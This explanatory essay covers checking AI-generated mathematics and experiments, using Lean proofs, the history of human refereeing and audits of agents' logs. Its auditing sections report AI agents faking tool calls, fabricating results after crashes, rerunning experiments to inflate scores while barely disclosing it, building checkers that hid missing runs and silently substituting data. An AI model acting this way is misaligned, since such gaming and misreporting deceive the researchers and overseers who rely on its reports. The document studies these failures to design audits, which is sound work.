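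The objection that formal proofs take too much effort and compute hasn't disappeared. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), only about 45% came with any Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the others because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that a proof assistant catches. Large formal proofs can also be slow to check. Anthropic's Fermat proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, on a machine with 96 cores. On one Erdős problem that AlphaProof Nexus had solved, every attempt by the prover in *h1* (2026) hit Lean's time limits. But even very large proofs can be checked. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a proof of 17 million lines about a day after its release. For a single lemma that many subagents are about to use,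 effort and compute are no longer good reasons to skip the formal proof, at least in a field that Mathlib covers well.

### Fields that Lean's library barely covers

Many fields don't have that coverage. AlphaProof Nexus succeeded mostly in areas such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation, where Mathlib is mature. Elsewhere, an agent may have a correct argument that relies on a standard theorem nobody has formalised. It then has to prove that theorem in Lean too. Adamczewski and Bloom note that this can take more work than the argument itself. An orchestrator that accepts only formal proofs would reject the correct argument along with the false ones.

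The Fermat run is the best reply so far. Within the 11 days, its agents formalised large parts of modern number theory that the proof needed and Mathlib lacked. In principle, agents could do the same for other fields. But Anthropic acknowledges that Mathlib wouldn't accept the code in its current form, so the next team may not find it easy to reuse. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that a rushed effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

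Fermat's Last Theorem is also an unusually favourable case, because its statement needs only whole numbers and powers. The advanced definitions are all in the proof, where a bad one can make the proof fail but can't change the theorem's statement. In a field where the statement itself needs new definitions, someone has to check each of them before a machine-checked proof can be trusted to establish the intended result. The late-2026 results have therefore weakened this objection mainly for theorems that can be stated with definitions already in Mathlib.

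### When to start writing formally

Mathematicians usually find a proof informally and fill in the details later. An agent that has to write valid Lean from the first line may give up on a good idea because the first step is tedious to formalise. It also gets little useful feedback along the way, since the kernel doesn't show when an unfinished proof is nearly right.

But the rule restricts only what the orchestrator accepts, so agents can still work in prose first. In the Putnam run, the orchestrator's assignments contained proof strategies in ordinary mathematical language, and Baudart and colleagues considered these hints critical. OpenAI took 88 hours to reach its Navier–Stokes result and another 17 to check it in Lean. The objection is therefore much weaker than it would be if agents had to think in Lean. However, nobody seems to have run the same agents with early and late formalisation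 to see how many ideas are lost.

If the orchestrator delays formal checking, other subagents may build on an informal lemma before anyone has formalised it. In the primes example, checking only at the end would have led the orchestrator to reject the final theorem, but B and C would already have wasted their work. The orchestrator would do better to let subagents explore in prose and ask for a formal proof of each lemma before assigning work that depends on it.

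## The case for human refereeing, and its record of errors

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it doesn't explain why the theorem is true or show whether it matters. Mathematicians leave those judgements, along with most of the checking, to referees, the experts who read a paper for a journal before it is accepted or rejected. An orchestrator could likewise treat its subagents' results as provisional until a human expert approves them.

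Experts often know that a claim is false before they have found the mistake. A number theorist would reject subagent A's lemma without testing any values, because no polynomial with whole-number coefficients gives a prime for every n unless it is constant. (In n² + n + 41, setting n = 41 makes all three terms divisible by 41.)

Readers can also catch an error in a long proof by asking whether its method would prove something known to be false. In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, circulated a manuscript of about a hundred pages claiming that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Readers soon asked whether the same method would also show that a problem called XORSAT is hard. XORSAT is easy, since it amounts to solving linear equations in bits, so any method that showed it to be hard had to contain an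 error. Within about a week, most experts who had looked closely thought the proof was beyond repair.

An expert who understands an argument can also improve it, as Lackenby did when he filled the gap in the AI co-mathematician's rejected proof. Referees must answer for their verdicts too, at least to the editor, while a subagent has no reputation to lose. But this accountability is limited, because referees are usually unpaid and anonymous, and if an error surfaces ten years later, people blame the author.

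### How a referee found the gap in Wiles's proof

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Cambridge on June 23, 1993, and submitted a manuscript of about 200 pages to the journal *Inventiones Mathematicae*. Simon Singh describes the review in *Fermat's Last Theorem* (1997). The editor, Barry Mazur, divided the manuscript among six referees. Nicholas Katz, a colleague of Wiles at Princeton, took one chapter and spent the summer checking it line by line with Luc Illusie in Paris. When Katz couldn't follow a step, he emailed Wiles, who usually resolved the question within a day or so, but in August Katz asked one that Wiles couldn't resolve.

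Wiles needed an upper bound on the size of an algebraic object called a Selmer group, and he had extended a technique developed by Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach to get it. The extension didn't work as generally as the proof required. Wiles found another approach in September 1994, with help from Richard Taylor, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published the repaired proof in 1995.

Katz had already heard this part of the argument earlier in 1993, in a course Wiles taught, and had noticed nothing wrong. A listener can't interrupt a lecture at every doubtful line, because the lecturer would never finish. As a referee, however, Katz had a single chapter to read, could stop wherever he liked, and had an author who was obliged to reply.

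An orchestrator can copy those conditions by giving each checker one part of a long proof and having the author answer questions until the checker has none left. A checker that gives a single verdict on all 200 pages may miss an error, as Katz did in the lecture room.

### What referees say they do

Few papers get the attention that Wiles's did. Mejía-Ramos and Weber (2014), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments. The mathematicians read colleagues' published proofs mostly for insight rather than to check them. They commonly relied on the reputation of the author and the journal, tried out steps on examples and concentrated on the main ideas. Their answers about refereeing were substantially different, so readers of a published paper don't act as a second round of referees and tend to assume that somebody has already checked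 it.

Editors don't seem to share one standard for that checking. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) surveyed them for *Peer Review and Knowledge by Testimony in Mathematics* and got differing answers on how much of a proof a referee has to verify. Authors also leave steps out on purpose, so referees have to judge which omissions are acceptable. *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (Andersen, 2020) describes this practice, drawing on interviews with mathematicians about their refereeing. In *Desperately Seeking Mathematical Truth* (2008), the number theorist Melvyn Nathanson wrote that many referees read the introduction and the statements of the theorems, glance at the proofs, and recommend publication if everything looks all right. This is one mathematician's opinion rather than a measurement, though it appeared in the American Mathematical Society's own magazine.

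Experiments support the worry about reputation. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Inglis and Mejía-Ramos showed research mathematicians an argument that was either anonymous or had a famous mathematician's name on it. The mathematicians found it more persuasive with the name in some conditions but not all.

Experts also disagree about short proofs. *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a brief argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and found substantial disagreement. Most of those who had accepted the argument stuck to their verdict even after hearing why others had rejected it. A human verdict therefore depends partly on the referee's standards. To get consistent decisions, an orchestrator would have to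 tell its referees how much detail it requires.

Cues such as a clumsy passage, an unfamiliar method or an unknown author help a referee with limited time decide where to read closely. These cues work fairly well on human authors, who tend to write badly about things they don't understand. They probably work less well on language models, which can write a false proof as fluently as a correct one.

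### Wrong proofs that lasted

Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted the proof until 1890, when Percy Heawood showed that it didn't work.

The mistake was in the case where an uncoloured region X has five neighbours that already use all four colours. Suppose the neighbours, in order around X, are blue, red, blue, yellow and green. Kempe wanted to recolour both blue neighbours so that X could be blue. His method was to swap two colours throughout a connected chain of regions.

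If a chain of red and yellow regions joins X's red neighbour to its yellow one, it acts as a wall. Kempe could then turn the blue neighbour behind it green without disturbing X's existing green neighbour. A second wall, of red and green regions, let him turn the other blue neighbour yellow. (If either wall is missing, a simpler swap frees red.)

Each swap is legitimate by itself, but the two walls can cross. The first swap may then turn part of the second wall from green to blue, which leaves a hole in it. Heawood drew a map on which this happens.

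Nobody could have found the error in Kempe's proof by colouring maps, because the four-colour theorem is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer, and even Heawood's map can be coloured with four colours. Subagent B's theorem is also true, so testing it on actual numbers would not reveal the error in its proof. Heawood found Kempe's error by testing his procedure rather than his conclusion, and an orchestrator can ask its checkers to do the same.

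Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his own errors in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). One was in a key lemma of a paper he had written in 1992–93. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing the error. It was discovered in 1999–2000, when Voevodsky lectured on the paper and Pierre Deligne, who was taking notes, checked every step. Voevodsky couldn't prove the lemma as stated, but he proved a weaker one that was enough for his purposes. He concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

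In a team of agents, a label such as "verified" can have the same effect as a trusted name. The seminars didn't help much because everyone in them wanted to use the result. Deligne read slowly and assumed nothing. This kind of reading takes a lot of effort, so an orchestrator would have to reserve it for the lemmas that most of the later work depends on.

The other error lasted longer. In 1991 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about infinity-groupoids, algebraic structures that they used to describe shapes. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper with a counterexample, but he did not identify the step where the original proof failed. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky believed the theorem until the autumn of 2013, 15 years after the counterexample.

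For 15 years a published proof and a published counterexample contradicted each other, and hardly anyone had a strong reason to find out which was wrong. An orchestrator could avoid this by suspending a result as soon as a serious counterexample arrives, and keeping it suspended until someone finds the error in the proof or the counterexample. It shouldn't let the author of the proof decide which is wrong. Voevodsky himself responded by starting to work with proof assistants.

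### When the proof is too long

In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof had about 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees, who held seminars on it and worked for about four years. They reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but that they couldn't certify all of it and had "run out of energy". The journal published a version in 2005.

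Hales was not satisfied with 99% certainty, so in 2003 he started a project to produce a formal proof. He and his collaborators finished it in 2014. The theorem held, although they had to correct errors in the original text. The referees' estimate therefore looks reasonable, but 99% certainty would be a poor standard for an orchestrator that combines a hundred such results, because the small risks add up.

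On November 20, 2026, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. Conrad may not have reached the relevant pages yet, since a careful reading can take months. Still, the case suggests that a human referee of a long proof should have an AI checker's list of doubtful steps from the start.

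On the same day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the same hypothesis, made with Claude, in Lean code without a readable paper. He said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee reading ten pages a day, 250 days a year, would need a century to finish. For now, the only practical reason to believe such a proof is that it passes Lean's check, and mathematicians may take years to work out why it succeeds.

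### How often published mathematics is wrong

These cases show how errors survive but not how common they are. Nobody seems to have measured what share of published theorems are false. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote in *How to Write a Proof* (1995) that as many as a third of papers in mathematical journals may contain mistakes, including incorrect theorems. He described the evidence as anecdotal, so the figure is too unreliable to use in calculations. Counting published corrections would give only a lower limit, because a correction appears only if someone finds the error and the author admits it.

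The nearest thing to a measurement comes from machine learning. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in peer-reviewed papers, such as errors in formulas, derivations and tables. The checker found an average of 5.9 mistakes per paper at NeurIPS 2025, up from 3.8 in 2021. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263 (83.2%). Most of the mistakes were minor, and machine learning conference reviewers work faster than mathematics journal referees, so these figures don't give an error rate for mathematics. They do show that refereed papers can contain many small, unreported errors.

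Human mathematicians' errors are often repairable. Wiles found another way to complete his proof, Voevodsky's weaker lemma was enough, and Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours suffice. One likely reason is that a good mathematician has several grounds for believing a theorem before writing the proof. A subagent may have no grounds beyond an assignment to prove the statement, so a gap in its proof is less likely to be repairable than a similar gap in a paper by Wiles.

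### 722 manuscripts in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. If two referees each spent one working week on every manuscript, the reviews would take 1,444 weeks of work, or about 30 years for one person working full time.

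Lean reduced the burden of human checking but didn't remove it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%, and that about 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. People still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the original problems, which nobody had done by October 10. The remaining results had only written proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

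OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error less than 24 hours after the release (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The same failure occurs in the invented example with subagents A, B and C, except that here somebody went back and checked the first result. One of the withdrawn manuscripts is dated September 18, so OpenAI had it for 18 days before publishing it.

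*OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and fixing an outdated citation. OpenAI announced the sign error itself, and a spokesperson said the company welcomed mathematicians' scrutiny and would withdraw any paper it couldn't fix. Whoever spotted the error did so far faster than a journal could have found referees.

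The withdrawals and revisions affected 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the release. That isn't an error rate either, because it covers only what came to light in the first few days, and some of the revisions had nothing to do with errors in proofs. People find easy mistakes in papers they care about first, so a subtle gap in an obscure paper could go unnoticed for as long as Kempe's did.

Two results in the release show where referees' time would be most useful. One is a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain strip, which four other papers in the release cite. OpenAI formalised the proof, someone outside the company replicated the check, and an expert can read the nine-line formal statement in a few minutes. The other is a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other results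 from the release, both of which Leech and colleagues listed as unconfirmed. A referee who read only the 62 pages could correctly find no fault in them and still approve a theorem that has no proof, so it would make more sense to start with the two results it relies on.

Experts also have to decide which results matter, because a Lean check produces the same "accepted" for a major proof as for a trivial one. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

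Referees may also refuse. An independent group of professional mathematicians, whose Chinese name translates as the Human Mathematics Association, objected on October 7 that mathematicians hadn't asked for this work. It called the mass release a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop cooperating with OpenAI. The Fields medallist Terence Tao reposted the statement, 金融界 reported. Peer review relies on people reading one another's papers as a favour, and they may not feel obliged to do this 722 times for a company.

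### What the advisory group recommends

A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had published advice on how to do it. The group has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. It formed after OpenAI approached some of these mathematicians about an advisory board and they decided to set up an independent group instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, stresses that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

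AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The group begins by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. For companies that do it anyway, its advice depends on whether anyone understands the proof. If a mathematician fully understands it and takes responsibility for it, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody understands it yet, the company should search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, credit them, and have a model rewrite the proof in the style of a normal paper. It should also meet several conditions on disclosure, which OpenAI met only in part:

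| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI company controls and that records changes | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Ten results |
| Publish the time and estimated cost of each result | Estimates of computing, in terms of ChatGPT Pro use |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state clearly what is missing | Complete Lean proofs for about 42% of results |
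| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Results on 372 of about 4,000 problems |

OpenAI said that it had drawn on the group's advice and was still looking at repositories run by mathematicians.

The last row of the table matters to a referee because it bears on how many of the results could be false. If every unsuccessful attempt had produced a false proof and OpenAI's checks had wrongly passed 1% of them, about 37 of the 372 results, or one in ten, would be false. The real figure could be much lower, because a model may report that it has no proof. But a referee can't make this estimate without knowing how many problems the model tried. An orchestrator has this number for its own subagents and could include it with every result it sends to a human.

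The recommendations on prompts and reasoning would help referees too. Ten of the results have summaries that show an expert what the model attempted before it found the proof. For the others, the expert has only the finished text. A journal referee normally gets no more than that, but can write to the author with questions, as Katz did.

Mathematicians seem to want to use both Lean and human referees. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the conclusions of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry who met in late October. They recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice, with experts guiding the libraries that formal proofs depend on. They also want universities to reward work such as checking and explaining other people's results, which has traditionally done little for a career. AGMAI wants AI companies to help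 pay for the work of understanding their results, and wants existing nonprofit institutions to decide who gets the money. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI.

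## The case for auditing the record in experimental research

A referee can check a proof from the page because every step of the argument should be there, but a reader can check much less of an experimental paper. If the paper reports that a classifier reached 85.6% accuracy, the reader can't tell from the page whether anyone ran the experiment, whether the figure came from the run described, or whether the agent tried twenty times and kept the best result. Lean's kernel could confirm that 1,712 correct answers out of 2,000 make 85.6%, but not that the 1,712 came from a real run.

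An orchestrator can treat a subagent's report as a list of claims and test each one against evidence that the subagent didn't write, such as a log of its commands or a fresh run of its code. It then makes no difference how confident or candid the subagent is. Smyth and colleagues measured overclaiming in much the same way, by comparing reports with transcripts. Many of these tests are bookkeeping, so they don't need an expert in the field.

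Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much logs and code help an auditor find faults in research. They had a language model audit projects by two open-source research systems for four faults, such as training on the test data. Half the projects had the fault in question. With only the finished paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. It still flagged 30% of the sound projects, so a flag should prompt a second look rather than automatic rejection. The auditor was a fast, cheap model from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

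### Keeping the evidence out of the subagent's hands

An audit needs a log that the subagent can't edit, so the software that runs the tools should record each command and its full output where the subagent has no write access. If a subagent puts a faked tool call in its transcript, as some of OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident, the log should contain no matching entry. The AI company Prime Intellect uses a setup of this kind for agents that try to train a model to a fixed level of error in as few steps as possible. The dataset is read-only, and the agent's only route out of its sandbox is a proxy that logs the traffic. The agent has to run a set script to claim a record for fewest steps.

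The orchestrator should also compute the scores itself. A subagent that has trained a classifier can hand over the classifier's answers to the test questions, and the orchestrator's script can count how many are right.

Letting the subagent write the checking script brings the original problem back. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but its launch script left out one of the settings for all four. The model then built a completion checker from the launch script's list, and the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. A checker built from the original plan would have found the missing experiments.

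A log can also accurately record a bogus experiment. To guard against that, the orchestrator can rerun the submitted code on a clean machine with the original data, so that leftover files and hand-edited results can't affect the outcome. But someone still has to read the code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents over twelve weeks. The agents wrote papers, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. When the journal's referees stopped during a credit outage, the agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions instead, and within 15 minutes it found that the code didn't match the claims in any of them. One script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer, so rerunning it would have reproduced the false result.

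Reruns don't stop a subagent from choosing its luckiest result to report either. Suppose a change doesn't affect a classifier's average accuracy, but accuracy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The best of twenty runs will typically score about 0.9 points above the method's true average, even though the results of all twenty are genuine.

Current agents do this knowingly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training language models. When they struggled, both reran nearly identical training, and their transcripts show they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the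 reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

Some research systems select this way by design. Machine-learning researchers normally use validation data to choose between versions of a method and leave the test data alone until the end. Luo and colleagues gave AI Scientist v2 five candidate experiments and recorded which one it chose to report. It picked the candidate with the best training and validation scores 82% of the time and never picked the worst. The researchers then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The system picked that candidate 49% of the time.

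The remedy is to keep some data that no subagent sees and to test the finished method on it once. If subagents learn their scores on it and try again, they will start selecting on the hidden data too. A lucky training run may also have produced a model that really is better even if the method is not, so the orchestrator should retrain with new random seeds before it credits the method.

Luo and colleagues also secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so no legitimate method could score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. An orchestrator could use the same check. AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of twenty runs and 97.5% in a fourth. It got these scores by replacing the dataset with a subset or with its own synthetic data, not by looking at the test labels, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose the replacement.

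Finally, the orchestrator can require a ledger that links each claim to the file, entry and run behind it. The agents in Ahmad and Schmidgall's experiment kept such a ledger for 1.92 million reported numbers. Other agents then recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested.

### From invented results to misplaced ones

In 2025, an agent whose experiment failed might make up the results. In *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran experiments for ten machine-learning research tasks, and in eight of them the results came from synthetic or placeholder data. Later papers cite this as a rate of about 80%, but it covers only ten tasks by one agent that is now old, and a language model made the judgement. The logs are more informative than the rate because they show that when its code crashed, the agent tended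 to generate plausible numbers, even with explicit instructions not to fabricate results. Human reviewers caught some cases from the generated paper alone, such as a random baseline that scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. The model judge caught more because it could read the code and logs.

In a more recent study by Lee and colleagues, ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, supplied 15 unpublished ideas for follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every idea. GPT-6 Astra judged all 135 submissions against conditions that the agents had seen in advance, including that every number must trace to a log entry. Of these, 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 falsely claimed that work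 had been completed. Breaking a single condition was enough to fail, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the paper was fraudulent. But 104 would still have failed if they had needed to meet only 90% of the conditions.

Newer agents mostly do better. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, passed on none. Invented results also seem to have become rarer, since the judge found hard-coded results in only two submissions, though that category is narrower than MLR-Bench's. None of the 135 papers met the scientists' full standard.

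Astra graded its own work here, which is a weakness. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regrades 30 of the submissions with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. OpenAI's agents still came out cleanest, but the new judge passed 12 of the 30 submissions, compared with Astra's 6. The ranking of companies is therefore more believable than any particular pass rate.

In the main part of that study, the researchers investigated where the unsupported numbers came from. They sampled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions. For each number, an annotator saw the passage in the paper and the three closest matches in the agent's result files, and could also search the other files. The annotators never saw the verdicts of the checking program, which the researchers later tested against the annotators' labels.

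Forty-five of the numbers were settings or extraction errors. Of the 211 actual results, 158 traced to the right source, 47 existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 had no source that the annotators could find. Misattribution therefore accounted for 89% of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 81% after weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers. The six without a source may not have been invented, because an agent can compute a value without saving it. With similar weighting, roughly a quarter to a third of the reported results lacked proper support.

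In one paper, the agent credited its own method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. Another paper reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the only matching value in the files was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds.

Both annotators were members of the research team. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled, after the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers blind, five labels changed, all towards misattribution, so the study may understate the problem. The study covers only one benchmark, and the mix could differ elsewhere.

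Misattribution needs a different remedy from fabrication, because the agent did the work but then lost track of which result was which. A program that copies each value from the result files into the paper would help.

### Tracing one accuracy figure

In an invented example, subagent E tests a filter that removes mislabelled photographs from a classifier's training data. It reports that the filter raises accuracy on 2,000 test photographs from 84.4% to 85.6%, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. An auditor follows the second figure back to its source:

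| Where the auditor looks | What is there |
|---|---|
| Sentence in the report | 85.6% with the filter, mean of three runs |
| Table in the report | With filter 85.6%, without filter 84.4% |
| Log file | Three runs with the filter: 84.3%, 85.6%, 83.5% |
| Code | Which data each run used, and whether the filter was on |

The sentence and the table agree, but this proves little because E wrote both. The log shows that 85.6% is the result of the second run alone. The mean of the three runs is 84.5%, so the filter gained 0.1 points, not 1.2. An auditor who only searched the log for "85.6" would have missed the error, because the number appears there.

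The auditor should open the code even when the mean is right. The script might have scored photographs from the training data, or stopped training when the test score peaked. Either error would give a figure that matches the log but is too high. The auditor can also use the saved predictions to recount the correct answers, which here should come to 1,686, 1,712 and 1,670.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that automates the step from the paper to the result files. It finds entries that match the reported value and measures how many words their labels share with the text around the number. It then repeats the search with decoys. If 85.4 or 85.8 would have matched just as well as 85.6, the match means little. The researchers compared the program with a plain search and with Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the same passages and matches as the annotators:

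| Test | Properly sourced numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 158 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 | 19 |
| Checking program | 78 | 7 |

The plain search is almost useless, since a misattributed number is by definition somewhere in the files. The program is much stricter, but it fails to approve about half of the properly sourced numbers in the sample, and about two thirds after weighting. An orchestrator could let the program approve what it can and send the rest to a model or a person, but it shouldn't treat the rest as false. In the final test on fresh submissions, 19 of the 31 numbers the program didn't approve were fine.

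The program also does not verify the result files, which the agent's own code produced. A subagent that wrote false values into a neatly labelled file would pass, and only a rerun or an independent score would expose it.

### Cost and length

Auditing evidence usually takes far less time than producing it. Lee and colleagues' agents spent 1,943 hours on their submissions, and grading took 63 hours, or about 3% as long. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested models on finding errors in policy evaluation papers. On papers with a single error, the best model's detection rate rose from about 30% to 99% in the eighteen months to July 2026. The lowest price of catching half the errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

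Repeating an experiment can take as many resources as the original run, so an orchestrator could limit reruns to results that later work depends on, plus a random sample of the rest. If it reran one in ten of those remaining results, a subagent that had faked five of them would have a 41% chance of being caught (1 − 0.9⁵). Sampling is therefore useful for deterring fabrication, but it would miss most faked results.

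The cheapest reviews can be a false economy. In Ahmad and Schmidgall's experiment, the agents' journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Its referees, who read only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation.

An auditor can test a specific claim without reading the whole record if something points to the relevant entry. This addresses another objection, that the records are too long for anyone to read. Kimi-K3, one of the agents that Lee and colleagues tested, typically took about 4,400 recorded steps to produce a paper. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that builds such pointers from an agent's session. The tool keeps the raw record, groups it into larger steps, and links each claim to the actions, files and checks that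 support it. The paper's examples from data analysis and coding show that the idea is workable, but not how many errors the tool would catch.

An orchestrator can audit the record only if subagents keep one. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate versions of the required files, such as a dated plan or a training log for each run. An orchestrator should ask for these files at the start and refuse results that arrive without them.

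It should also randomly select which numbers to check. Opus 5.5 did well with the official judge, which examined only a few headline figures in each paper. But Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program could certify 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers suspect that Opus 5.5's headline figures were right and many of its other numbers were hard to trace, though they haven't confirmed this.

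### True numbers and wrong conclusions

The hardest objection to answer is that a paper can pass every one of these tests and still be wrong. In the corrected version of E's experiment, the filter gains 0.1 points, while the three runs with the filter differ by as much as 2.1. E can't conclude from this that the filter helps, but three runs are also too few to rule out a small effect. Agents often conclude from such results that there is no effect. Of 552 abstracts in Ahmad and Schmidgall's experiment that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none, according to Maier. In one case, agents sent too many requests and plotted the thousands of resulting rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A ledger wouldn't have prevented this, because it would have linked every point on the graph to a real file.

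A real score can also mislead readers about what the agent discovered. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method it was supposed to rediscover. Owen and Bye believe that the model had memorised the method in training. Its write-up didn't mention the source, and comparing the numbers with log files would not have revealed it.

Auditors can test some interpretations by turning an objection into an experiment. One guest editor of the agents' journal converted 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. These tests overturned the paper's headline conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor. An orchestrator that tested only the major objections would therefore have missed some wrong conclusions.

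## Whether several checkers are better than one

An orchestrator can get a second opinion on a proof in minutes, and a third takes no longer. Supporters of adversarial checking count several approvals as strong evidence. Critics reply that checkers built on the same language model will miss the same errors, so the extra approvals may add almost nothing. Both sides accept that a checker can be wrong, but they disagree about whether different checkers are wrong about the same proofs.

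### What an extra approval is worth

Suppose 1 candidate proof in 100 is right, and a checker passes 90% of right proofs and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The checker passes 90 of the right ones and 990 of the wrong ones, so a proof with one approval has a 90 in 1,080 chance of being right, or 8.3%.

The orchestrator sends those 1,080 proofs to a second checker with the same error rates. If its errors are independent of the first checker's, it passes 81 of the 90 right proofs and 99 of the 990 wrong ones, and the chance that a passed proof is right rises to 45%. A third independent approval raises it to 88%. Each independent approval multiplies the odds that a proof is right by nine, because a right proof is nine times as likely to pass as a wrong one.

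Independence here means that a wrong proof that fooled one checker is no more likely than any other wrong proof to fool the next. If the checkers always make the same mistakes, the second and third pass all 1,080 proofs and the figure stays at 8.3%.

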